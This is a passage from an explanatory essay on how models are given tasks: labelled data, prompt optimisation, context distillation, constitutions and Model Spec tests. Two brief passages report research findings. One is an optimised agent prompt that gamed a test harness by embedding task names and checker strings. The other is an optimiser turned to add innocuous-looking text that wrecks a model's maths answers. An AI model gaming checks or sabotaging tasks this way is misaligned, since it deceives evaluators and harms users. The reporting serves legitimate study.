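| Demonstrations | about 13,000 | A written answer | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Comparisons | about 33,000 | A ranking of four to nine model answers | Training the reward model |
| Practice prompts | about 31,000 | No labels | Reinforcement learning |

Ranking saves labour, since one ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons.

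The contractors had not written the customers' prompts, so they had to infer what each customer wanted, and they skipped prompts whose task was very unclear. They also considered what customers wanted but left unsaid, such as a true answer. The researchers wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room, but the contractors still agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues accept that a contractor could read a prompt differently from how the customer meant it. In terms of the earlier formula, the training data described the contractors' *f*, which might not match the customer's.

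Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a prompt that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and the best one reduced InstructGPT's share to 71%. On tasks where the answer should use only the material supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

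Many of the judges had also produced the training data, which could have biased the result towards InstructGPT, but a separate group of judges preferred it at about the same rate. The judges were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, so the comparison is less informative about other people's preferences.

InstructGPT also had faults that the researchers suspected came from the data. It hedged on simple questions, perhaps because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims. It also accepted false premises, perhaps because few training prompts contained them. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories.

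### The designer's decisions

The shop's manager faces the same choices as OpenAI's researchers, on a smaller scale. Her archive is the obvious source of inputs, but a random sample of 2,000 requests would contain many examples of common faults and few, if any, of rare ones. If one request in 2,000 involves a gift card, there is a 37% chance that her sample contains none. She can search the archive for such cases or invent some. Like OpenAI, she should also put all of a customer's messages in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the woman with the dead blender could appear in both, and the test would be too easy.

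The archive also holds the staff's decisions, but a clerk may have approved a late return because the customer had phoned in time. If the record doesn't mention the call, the training example contains only a late request and an approval. Relabelling the requests from the text alone would avoid this. The manager could do it herself, hire someone, or have a model write examples from her policy and check them.

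Anyone else who labels examples needs guidelines, and guidelines can conflict. OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If the shop instructs its clerks to be generous in doubtful cases and also to escalate unclear ones, two careful clerks could label the same request differently.

For cost reasons, only one contractor labelled most of OpenAI's comparisons, which made disagreements hard to find. The manager could have two clerks label the same 200 requests. Where they differ, asking them why would probably be more useful than having a third clerk break the tie. They may understand "faulty" differently, in which case she should fix the guidelines and have them relabel the requests. Pooling the comparisons hides such disagreements. The Bradley-Terry formula produces the same score gap of 1 when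 every labeller picks one draft 73% of the time as when 73% of labellers always pick it and the rest always pick the other.

The manager then has to decide which examples to throw out. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took much of its training data from internet forums. From the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, it kept only answers with a score of at least 10, and dropped those that were too short, too long or in the first person. Training a smaller model on data without these quality and style filters lowered its average rating by half a point on a six-point scale. The manager would remove names, card numbers and every decision from before last spring, because the return period was still 14 days then.

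The last choice is how much of each kind of case to include. Suppose 80% of the archive consists of approvals, 15% of refusals and 5% of escalations. Zhou and colleagues evened out their forum topics by sampling with a *temperature* of 3, which usually means taking the cube root of each share and rescaling. For the shop, this gives about 51% approvals, 29% refusals and 20% escalations. The model is then trained on four times as many escalations, but it may also escalate too readily when the evidence is thin.

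### More examples from the same labour

The decisions get harder when many people share the work. *PromptSource* (Nayak, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool and a public collection of prompts from BigScience, a volunteer research project. Contributors wrote templates with gaps, and a program filled the gaps from existing datasets. One such dataset, SNLI, holds 570,000 pairs of sentences, labelled for whether one follows from the other. A contributor can turn the whole dataset into training examples by writing one sentence, such as "If {premise} is true, is it also true that {hypothesis}?"

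Writing a prompt still took some work. The contributor read about the dataset, tried the wording on several entries, recorded what the prompt was for, and then wrote variants, ideally five to ten or more per dataset. Other contributors reviewed every prompt. They couldn't check quality by measuring agreement, because the variants were supposed to differ, so they developed guidelines over several rounds. One rule was that a non-specialist adult should be able to understand the task. The collection grew to more than 2,000 prompts for about 170 datasets.

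Researchers used part of the collection to train a series of models called T0. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from the T0 data, and the resulting model did slightly worse on their customers' prompts than GPT-3 fine-tuned on the 13,000 demonstrations alone. They attribute this to public datasets favouring tasks whose answers a program can check, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. The test prompts came from the same source as the demonstrations, which gave the demonstrations an advantage, but the manager gets the same advantage from using her own archive.

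### How many examples it takes

Zhou and colleagues went much further in favouring care over quantity. They fine-tuned LIMA, a model with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 examples. Of these, 750 came from forums and how-to articles, 200 were written by the researchers and 50 came from an existing collection of tasks. They used no preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. Crowd workers judged LIMA's answers to be as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 machine-generated examples.

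In further tests on the smaller model, Zhou and colleagues found that increasing the number of examples up to 16-fold didn't improve the answers, but making the questions more varied did. LIMA's training data contained no conversations, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns when people chatted with it. After the researchers added 30 dialogues to the data, it failed on 1 of 46. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use, which they call the *superficial alignment hypothesis*.

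Zhou and colleagues admit that assembling the 1,000 examples took significant mental effort that would be hard to scale up. The set also included only 13 examples of refusing a harmful request, and LIMA responded safely to only 6 of 10 malicious requests.

A more serious objection is that people's preferences between chat answers may not show whether the answers are right. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on the LIMA data and, separately, on 1,000 school maths problems. On new maths problems, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the maths version 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, comparing the two models' answers, preferred the LIMA version's 84% of the time. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 maths examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to the full 7,500.

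Raghavendra and colleagues did this work at Scale AI, which sells training data and benefits if customers need a lot of it. But they used public benchmarks, and their results don't depend on anyone's taste in answers. Across several tasks, accuracy *P* grew with the number of examples *D* roughly as

$$P\propto D^{1/b}.$$

If *b* were 10, raising accuracy from 80% to 88% would take 2.6 times as many examples, and raising it from 88% to 97% would multiply the number by 2.6 again. The manager can therefore expect each further improvement to require more additional examples than the one before.

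Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, partly reconcile the two sides. They define the complexity of a task *T* at a score δ, for a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that gets the model to that score:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}.$$

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or weight changes, all in compressed form. Nobody can compute the minimum, but any program that works gives an upper limit on it.

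Vergara-Browne and colleagues found a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, that raised the pretrained Olmo3 32B's accuracy on the maths problems from less than 30% to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer ones barely improved on that. For the smaller SmolLM3, however, accuracy kept rising until the program reached about 6 gigabytes. So a few examples can be enough for a good score, but the best score may take far more information. The shortest useful programs mostly contained prompts, and the longest contained weight changes.

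The lengths that Vergara-Browne and colleagues report cover the finished program but not the human work of finding it, and a half-kilobyte prompt might take someone a week to find. They also found that program length beyond about a kilobyte made little difference for models that a developer had already post-trained. This may be partly because the developers had included training data for the same benchmarks. Still, the manager can probably use fewer examples if she starts from a model that someone else has paid to train on millions of other requests.

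### Who makes the examples now

Preparing training examples has become an industry. *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian finance site Мінфін, relays a Business Insider report on Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to train AI models. In February 2026 Mercor had more than 30,000 contractors and paid them over $1.5 million a day in total, or about $50 each. Some earned up to $100 an hour, so many others must have worked only occasionally or for much less. Business Insider interviewed more than 60 data labellers around the world. The work could bring in thousands of dollars a month, but it was often monotonous and chaotic, and sometimes morally draining.

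*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises a report by The Information on Mercor's finances. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of AI models such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Roughly two-thirds of its revenue, or about $410 million over the six months, goes to contractors. Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI sell similar services, so the industry total must be considerably higher.

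Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in November in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that investors had valued the company at $20 billion, and wrote that more than five million experts in its network were getting paid to train AI models. If $410 million went to five million people, they would have received an average of about $80 each in half a year. The five million probably include a great many people who have done little or no work.

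Foody also argues that a model needs to learn how a particular company does a task, including its policies and quality standards. He sells this service, but the shop's 30-day return period is a good example of what he means, because outside lawyers could not supply it however much work they did.

Published figures on how much training data now comes from models are hard to find. *SpecAlign* put the cost of a generated example at about four cents, so machine-made examples could easily outnumber human ones even where most of the money goes to people. Some of the human work is also moving from writing answers to building environments where models can practise. Mercor bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications where AI agents can attempt tasks.

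### Rules that nobody can state

This labour is easier to justify when people can't write down what they want. In *When to Fine-Tune — and When Not To*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that has to decide whether to give a frustrated customer a refund or pass her to a manager. A developer can put a company's written procedures for its staff in a prompt. But Ng argues that fine-tuning can be a good approach if even people need to see many examples before they can do the job.

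He suggests that prompting might get such a chatbot to take the right action 95% of the time, and fine-tuning might raise that to 99%. At a thousand requests a day, errors would drop from 50 to 10. He reports good results from fine-tuning on 100 examples or fewer in some applications. His team also fine-tuned a model to write like him, because his habits of speech were too numerous to list in a prompt.

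The comparison with people is persuasive. A new clerk learns what a reasonable exception looks like by watching other clerks, and much of what they learn is never written in the staff handbook. But the argument supports using examples more than it supports changing weights, because examples can also go in the prompt. Krazius and colleagues found that five well-chosen examples did about as well as hundreds of arbitrary ones. Ng himself recommends trying prompts with examples before fine-tuning. He estimates that perhaps 75% of the teams he sees using fine-tuning could get good results with simpler methods, and most of his own teams' applications don't use it. These numbers are his impressions, but he teaches fine-tuning and has no obvious reason to play it down.

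Examples also include habits the staff followed without thinking. If the clerks escalated more requests on Fridays because the manager was in the office, the labels would contain that pattern. The clerks may be following an unwritten rule that reflects subtle good judgement, or they may have no consistent rule. The manager can find out which only by comparing how different people decide the same cases.

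### The work after training

After training, the manager still has to check whether it worked, and the loss is not a reliable guide. Ouyang and colleagues kept training after the loss on held-out demonstrations had started to rise, and people's ratings of the answers improved. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar pattern and chose among versions of LIMA by judging its answers to 50 held-out prompts.

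Checking Ng's 99% takes more cases than the rough test of a prompt did. If the assistant were right only 99% of the time, it would have just under a 5% chance of getting 299 fresh requests all right. So 299 correct decisions without a mistake would give the manager 95% confidence that it does better than that. To allow for one mistake, she needs to plan for 473 requests from the start. Labelling 473 requests at a minute each takes almost eight hours, compared with about three for the prompt's 185 cases.

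Suppose the shop then cuts its return period from 30 days to 21. She can update a prompt by changing one number, but in the training data every approval between day 22 and day 30 is now wrong. If those approvals make up 12% of her two thousand requests, she has to revise 240 labels before anyone can retrain the model, and correct the test set as well. She could avoid most of this work by leaving the return period in the prompt and using the examples only for judgements that are hard to write down.

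The base model can also change. Ng warns that a provider may stop serving a model that a company has fine-tuned, so he sees an advantage in open models, whose weights a company can download and keep. If that happens, the manager's labels remain useful, but somebody has to repeat the training and the tests because the weight changes fit only the old model. A prompt also needs new tests on a new model, but it can run there immediately.

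Fine-tuning can damage abilities that the examples never mention. During reinforcement learning, InstructGPT became worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension, choosing sensible endings for short passages, and translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax". Increasing β, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, did not fully reverse the loss. Mixing pretraining text into the training worked better. InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 at choosing passage endings but remained behind on translation and reading comprehension.

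The shop could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the manager trains the assistant on two thousand one-word decisions, it may become worse at explaining a refusal to a customer. A test set of only decisions would not reveal this, so she should include some requests for replies, even if she doesn't yet plan to have the assistant write any.

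## Turning examples into prompts and prompts into training data

A program can use the manager's two thousand old decisions to write a prompt, which is an alternative to fine-tuning a model on them. Another program can turn her written policy into training data, so that a model trained on it follows the policy without having it in the prompt. If both conversions worked perfectly, she could start from whichever specification was easier to produce and choose between prompting and fine-tuning on price alone.

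### From examples to a prompt

A *prompt optimiser* is a program that rewrites a prompt to raise its score on a set of examples. DSPy, which Khattab and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a framework for building systems around such programs. The developer declares the inputs and output of each step, for instance "request and order record → decision", and supplies some examples and a *metric*, a function that scores the output. DSPy then searches for a prompt that scores well, so she doesn't have to word it herself.

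One of its early methods runs the system on the examples, keeps the runs whose final output passes the metric, and adds them to the prompt as demonstrations. This can produce demonstrations for steps that nobody labelled. If the refund assistant first summarises the complaint and then decides, the manager only needs to label the decisions, because the summaries from successful runs become examples for the first step. A later optimiser, MIPROv2, also proposes instructions and searches for a good combination of instructions and examples.

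A failed run contributes little to these demonstrations, even though its record may show exactly what went wrong. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, built an optimiser that uses this record. It sets aside some of the examples for choosing between prompts and then repeats four steps:

1. GEPA picks a prompt from a pool, which at first contains only the developer's starting prompt, and runs the system on a few examples.
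2. A feedback function scores each run and adds an explanation in words, such as a compiler's error message or the criterion that the output failed.
3. A language model receives the prompt, the scores, the explanations and the full record of the runs, including any reasoning and tool calls. It diagnoses the failures and writes a revised prompt.
4. GEPA tries the revision on the same few examples. If the score goes up, the revision joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on all the examples that it set aside.

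When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the set-aside examples.

In the case of the dead blender, the record would show that the assistant counted 33 days to the customer's second message. The feedback could include the manager's reason for approving the request, which was that the customer first wrote on day 28. The language model could then propose much the same sentence that the manager added by hand.

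The choice of which prompt to revise in step 1 matters. Suppose one prompt gets eight of ten set-aside requests right, and another gets only seven but is the only one to handle gift cards correctly. An optimiser that always revised the top scorer would never build on the second prompt. GEPA keeps every prompt that does best on at least one example, unless another prompt does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. It then picks one of these at random, favouring those that do best on more examples. On four tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points over the starting prompt, compared with 6.1 points when GEPA always revised the top scorer.

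The resulting prompts can be long. One system that answers questions by searching twice started with a one-line prompt asking for a query. GEPA expanded the prompt into about a page of advice, including a warning not to rephrase the original question and a suggestion to search for whatever the first search had missed.

### GEPA and reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards each attempt relative to the average of a group of attempts at the same task. They report that GEPA did 6% better on average and up to 20% better, with up to 35 times fewer *rollouts*. A rollout is one run of the system together with its scoring. These are the scores for Qwen3 8B, an open model:

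| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (getting help from another model without leaking private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
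| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

The 6% is a difference in percentage points, and most of it comes from the two tasks that involve searching documents. On the other four, GEPA's average lead is less than one point, and GRPO is clearly better at competition maths. The factor of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO used 24,000. But there was no way to tell at that point that later prompts wouldn't be better, and GEPA's whole run took 3,593 rollouts. Across the six tasks, GEPA used about a sixth as many rollouts as GRPO.

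GRPO learned from scores alone, while GEPA also had the explanations, so the result doesn't show that putting the same information in a prompt works better than training on it. GEPA may appeal to the manager because it works on models whose weights she can't change. It raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2.

### When optimisation helps

In the earlier tests by Krazius and colleagues, a program that rewrote instructions after mistakes did not improve results. *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. With a smaller Qwen model, GEPA raised accuracy on IFBench from 35.0% to 39.1% but left accuracy on AIME 2025 at about 47%.

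An optimiser has to tell good prompts from bad ones by their scores, and the scores are noisy because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose it tries *N* prompts on one question, *M* times each, and each prompt has its own true success rate *p*. If a bar stands for the average over the prompts, the expected variance of the measured scores is

$$\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\,\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{M}\;+\;\overline{(p-\bar p)^2}.$$

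The left term is noise from the model's answers, and the right term is the real difference between the prompts. If two prompts succeed 90% and 70% of the time on a refund request and the optimiser tries each once, the left term is 0.075 and the right term is only 0.01. With 32 tries each, the left term falls to about 0.002.

Gao and colleagues found that prompts made a large difference on IFBench, but that on AIME the noise was larger than the difference. Adding more AIME problems made this worse, because a prompt that helped with one problem hurt on another, so the candidates all looked about equally good over a larger set. When the researchers trained their own optimiser on just the two problems where prompts differed most, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 47.0% to 54.0%. Another highly ranked pair gave 50.1%, and a smaller model gained little more than one point, so the larger gain may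 be partly due to a lucky choice of pair. On IFBench, using fewer examples gave worse results. The shop probably falls somewhere in between. Almost any sensible prompt will approve a request about a lamp that arrived broken yesterday, so a thousand requests like that would do very little to help the optimiser choose between prompts.

Sometimes a prompt optimiser raises scores mainly by getting the model to write answers in the form the answer key uses. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), the optimiser GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on 250 maths problems from 85.2% to 90.8%, while a manually engineered prompt gained a statistically insignificant 2 points. GEPA's prompt instructed the model to give exact values instead of decimals and to write multiple-choice answers in a particular format, so answers that had nearly matched the key now matched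 it exactly. Such instructions are useful if the task requires that format.

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) used GEPA to optimise a prompt for a command-line agent. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 195 and came to include the names of individual test tasks, exact file paths and strings that the checking program looked for. Anyone who reads the prompt can see these tricks, whereas they would be hidden in the weights if the model had learned them through reinforcement learning.

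Evidence on whether such prompts work with other models is mixed. Prompts that Agrawal and colleagues optimised for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score by 9 points, compared with 12 points for prompts optimised directly for GPT-4.1 Mini. But *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that GEPA's prompt worked best on the model it was optimised for, and that hand-written prompts beat it on both tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

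### What someone still has to supply

A prompt optimiser searches for prompts that raise whatever score it is given. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score, so that the optimiser GEPA searched for harmless-looking additions that made a model fail. It added facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the instructions for maths problems, and GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. The model usually ended its responses with the words "final answer" instead of an actual answer.

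Somebody therefore has to design a score that does more than mark answers right or wrong. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026) uses GEPA to help researchers decide which studies belong in a review. Its score combines correct labels, different penalties for different kinds of error, checks that the output is valid, and written feedback. The refund assistant's score would need the same parts. The manager would have to label requests, decide how much worse a wrongful refund is than a needless escalation, and preferably explain her decisions, since GEPA can use people's written explanations as feedback.

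If a label takes her a minute and an explanation another minute, 100 requests take more than three hours. She also has to test the finished prompt on fresh requests, which takes about three more hours by the earlier estimate. The optimiser saves her the drafting and redrafting, but she still does most of the work that fine-tuning would have required.

### From a prompt to the weights

Context distillation goes in the opposite direction, by training a model to behave without a prompt as it did with it. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes the standard form, in which the same model plays both teacher and student. The teacher receives the prompt *P* and a request *x*, while the student receives only *x*. Training changes the student's weights θ to minimise

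$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid P\oplus x)\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where θ<sub>0</sub> stands for the original weights and KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

When a customer wants to return the lamp after 45 days, the teacher, which has the policy in its prompt, assigns probabilities of 0.92 to "refuse", 0.03 to "approve" and 0.05 to "escalate". The student, which doesn't have the policy, starts at 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10, a divergence of 1.27. Training reduces this towards zero. Training on a label from the manager would push the probability of "refuse" towards 1, but here the student also learns the small probabilities the teacher assigns to the other two answers.

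For longer answers, a student trained only on the teacher's text gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* therefore trains the student on its own answers. It also reverses the order of the two models in the divergence, which penalises the student most for words that the teacher would almost never use. In the lamp example, the reversed divergence starts at 1.97, mainly because the student assigns such a high probability to approving.

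The manager needs no labels for this, only old requests and a good prompt. If the prompted model still counts the blender customer's 30 days to her second message, the student will learn to do the same, and correcting it will take another round of training.

### How much of the prompt survives

In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) measured how much of a prompt's effect survives distillation. They gave a model with half a billion weights 16 examples of a simple task, such as turning a word into its opposite or naming a country's capital. Across six tasks, the model scored an average of 0.3% without the examples, 89.3% with them in the prompt, and 88.0% after context distillation, with no examples in the prompt.

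On average, the distilled model nearly matched the prompted one because a 19-point gain at doubling numbers made up for losses on the other five tasks. These included losses of about 9 points on capitals and 8 on French translation.

Skianis and Likas tested other ways of putting the 16 examples into the weights, and the accuracy of these methods depended heavily on wording. When the test was rephrased as a question and answer, the model with examples in its prompt still got 89% right. Accuracy fell to 48% with a small fine-tuning update and to 13% with an edit that Claude Fable 5.1 had made directly to the weights. The researchers then told the editing models that their edits would be scored on four wordings. Average accuracy across the wordings rose from 32% to 78%, but accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%. A manager who trains a model on tidy requests should therefore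 also test it on requests written in capitals or that tell the story backwards.

Distillation also preserves multi-step behaviour unevenly. *Harness-Zero* (2026) distils a *harness* (the tools, stored notes and instructions around an agent) into the agent's model. For each habit, the researchers looked at spreadsheet tasks on which the original model showed it only with the harness. The distilled model inspected the workbook before editing it in all 32 cases, but ran its final script in only 52 of 75.

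*When Context Returns* (2026) found that putting the policy back into the prompt after distillation often made models worse, even on problems they could already solve without the prompt. An extra training term that keeps the model's answers the same with and without the prompt reduced the harm in 12 of 14 configurations.

Training a model on the text of a policy is different from training it on the behaviour that the policy produces. In *Encoding Context into LLM Weights*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B on single made-up facts, such as the registry code of an invented wharf. When they asked for the code, the model gave the right one only 1.5% of the time. Their method attaches a label to each text during training, then includes the label in the prompt with an instruction to use the text as context. This raised accuracy to 75.6%, but it still requires adding text to the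 prompt.

### Documents that write and grade the training data

Developers of large models use related methods with much longer documents. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic established the approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They had a model answer harmful requests, criticise its answers against a written principle, and revise them. They then fine-tuned the model on the revisions. Next, a model chose the better of two answers according to the principles, and the researchers used these choices to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. The principles thus replaced human judgements of harmfulness, but people still compared answers for helpfulness.

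Guan and colleagues at OpenAI took the idea further in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). They gave a model the relevant safety rules and had it reason about how the rules applied before answering. Another model, which could also see the rules, graded the results. The researchers kept the good ones, removed the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these examples. This is very close to context distillation, except that the model also learns to recall the rules and reason about them. In the reinforcement learning that followed, a grader with access to the rules supplied the reward.

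None of this requires people to write thousands of model answers, but somebody has to write the document. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), Anthropic's 2022 constitution had fewer than 350 words. The January 2026 version is roughly 75 times as long. OpenAI reports that dozens of people have contributed text to its Model Spec and that many more, from research to legal and communications, comment on it. The writers usually aim to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what the models currently do. The Model Spec also contains examples of good and bad answers, often to borderline questions. In one example, the assistant should help write a business plan for a tobacco company without first demanding an ethical justification.

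Besides their tests with the shipping charter, Baines and colleagues repeated an earlier toy study of the same kind of training, Model Spec Midtraining, on six models. The training texts linked a liking for cream cheese either to affordability or to America. The researchers found strong evidence that the texts changed the models' attitudes directly, for instance by making them more pro-American, but only weak evidence that the texts changed what the models learned from the later examples, with results that varied a lot between models.

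### Tests of the documents

Developers also have to test whether the trained models follow the document. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test, which uses 596 short conversations to cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec. In one, a developer has told the assistant to always reply with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. The assistant passes only if it writes a single haiku. GPT-4o complied in 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The questions are mostly simple and everyday, and the average gives no extra weight to serious failures.

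Models helped write the test, but researchers reviewed every conversation and every rubric (a short note on what counts as compliance). People also labelled sample responses so that the team could check the automatic grader against their labels. Guo and Wolfe say that the Model Spec should in theory be enough for grading, but that adding the rubrics made grading more accurate.

Different graders also read the document differently. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. The researchers had three leading models judge whether five OpenAI models' answers complied with the Model Spec. Any two judges agreed only about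 70% of the time. In 2022, OpenAI's contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons in a different task, so replacing labellers with a document and a model hasn't obviously made the judgements more consistent. *Mind the Gap* (2026), drawing on work by Buyl and colleagues, argues that when principles conflict or leave gaps, the outcome depends on the annotator or the training algorithm.

Zhang and colleagues also found that all five OpenAI models failed on 9.7% of the requests where their answers differed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they differed least. They take this as a sign of contradictions and gaps in the document. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) object that models can disagree because of their training or abilities, and that a contradiction stays hidden if every model resolves it the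 same way.

Xie and colleagues split the August 2026 version of the Model Spec into 405 rules and grouped related rules of equal authority. They then had Claude Opus 5 search each group for a situation in which two rules apply and no response satisfies both. It reported 13, and two human reviewers accepted five of them. In one, a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" because a program will read the output. One rule requires the assistant to translate without comment, and another requires it to point out the false premise.

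At least one of the five reported contradictions looks doubtful. In it, a mother describes how she put her child at risk, then asks the assistant to tell her she isn't a bad mom. Under one rule the assistant *may* be polite to spare someone's feelings, and under another it must not flatter. An assistant that declines to reassure her breaks neither rule, so by the researchers' definition this isn't a contradiction. Still, OpenAI's developers responded positively to the reports and began discussing them.

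The search cost only $55.62 in computing. The harder part was telling real contradictions from false alarms. When the researchers simply asked the model for contradictions in the same groups, it reported 221, of which only three were real. Giving it the whole document at once produced 16 reports, none of them real.

### Whether the choice of route is an engineering matter

Because these conversions are possible, the choice between prompting and training seems to be mostly an engineering decision when the task is narrow, the rules are stable and the score is reliable. Suppose the refund policy is 600 tokens long and the assistant handles a thousand requests a day. Distilling the policy into the weights would save processing 600,000 prompt tokens a day, and the manager could compare that saving with the cost of training. If she can't change the weights, she can give her labelled requests to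 a prompt optimiser.

But a specification loses some of its properties when it is converted. A prompt can be more robust to new wording, as the tests by Skianis and Likas suggest, and the manager can change its return period in seconds. She can also read the prompt to see what the optimiser has picked up. If the optimiser has turned the clerks' habit of escalating more requests on Fridays into a rule, she can delete that rule. A fine-tuned model might follow the same rule without anyone noticing.

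The conversions also depend on decisions someone has already made. If the manager has never decided what to do about a blender that breaks on day 31, the optimiser will have no label for that case, and a distilled model will learn whatever answer the prompted model happened to give.

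## Why a specification can fit several behaviours

The manager may know exactly how she would decide a case and still supply a specification that leaves it open. Suppose every request her clerks approved arrived within 30 days with a photo, and every request they refused arrived late without one. (Customers add photos through the shop's returns form, which they can't open after 30 days, so late customers send a plain email.) The manager knows that only the date matters, but a model trained on these decisions might learn to approve requests with photos.

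### What counts as task ambiguity

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, distinguish task ambiguity, where more than one task fits the specification, from ambiguous input, where the task is clear but the input doesn't contain the answer. An example of ambiguous input is asking whose phone it is in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone". A refund request that omits the delivery date has the same problem.

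Underspecification is the omission of a requirement that matters, which causes task ambiguity. The manager didn't say that photos don't count, so several incompatible behaviours fit what she supplied. Most omissions are harmless. She also didn't say to ignore the customer's spelling, but if her examples include good and bad spellers in each category, a rule based on spelling won't fit them.

Vagueness is a different problem. If the policy allows late requests "for a good reason", a stay in hospital clearly counts and forgetting clearly doesn't, but the manager may not have decided whether a three-week holiday does. In that case she has no answer to specify, whereas with the photos she has one and only needs to communicate it.

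A model can also fail because it lacks the ability, for instance if it miscounts the days between 28 January and 3 March. The manager can check for this by spelling the rule out in full. If the model still gets the case wrong, ambiguity isn't the cause.

### Why more of the same examples don't help

In the Bayesian account of prompting described earlier, a specification works by shifting the probability of each task. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. For a task τ and a specification *s*,

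$$p(\tau\mid s)\;\propto\;p(s\mid\tau)\;p(\tau).$$

The *prior*, *p*(τ), is the probability the model assigns to the task τ before it is given the specification *s*, and it depends on the model's pretraining. The *likelihood*, *p*(*s*|τ), is the probability that someone who wanted τ would have supplied *s*.

To compare the date rule with the photo rule, divide one probability by the other. If *s* consists of requests *x*<sub>*i*</sub> with decisions *y*<sub>*i*</sub>, this gives

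$$\frac{p(\tau_{\text{date}}\mid s)}{p(\tau_{\text{photo}}\mid s)}=\frac{p(\tau_{\text{date}})}{p(\tau_{\text{photo}})}\;\prod_i\frac{p(y_i\mid x_i,\tau_{\text{date}})}{p(y_i\mid x_i,\tau_{\text{photo}})}.$$

Suppose the two rules start out equally probable and clerks follow the rule 98% of the time. A request from day 12 with a photo is approved with probability 0.98 under either rule, so seeing it approved leaves the odds between the rules unchanged. The same is true of every other request in the archive. The odds are therefore still even after two thousand examples, and labelling another two thousand, which would take the manager about 33 hours, would not change them.

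A clerk's approval of a request from day 10 with no photo has a probability of 0.98 under the date rule and 0.02 under the photo rule. Adding this one example therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the date rule by 49, which raises its probability from 50% to 98%.

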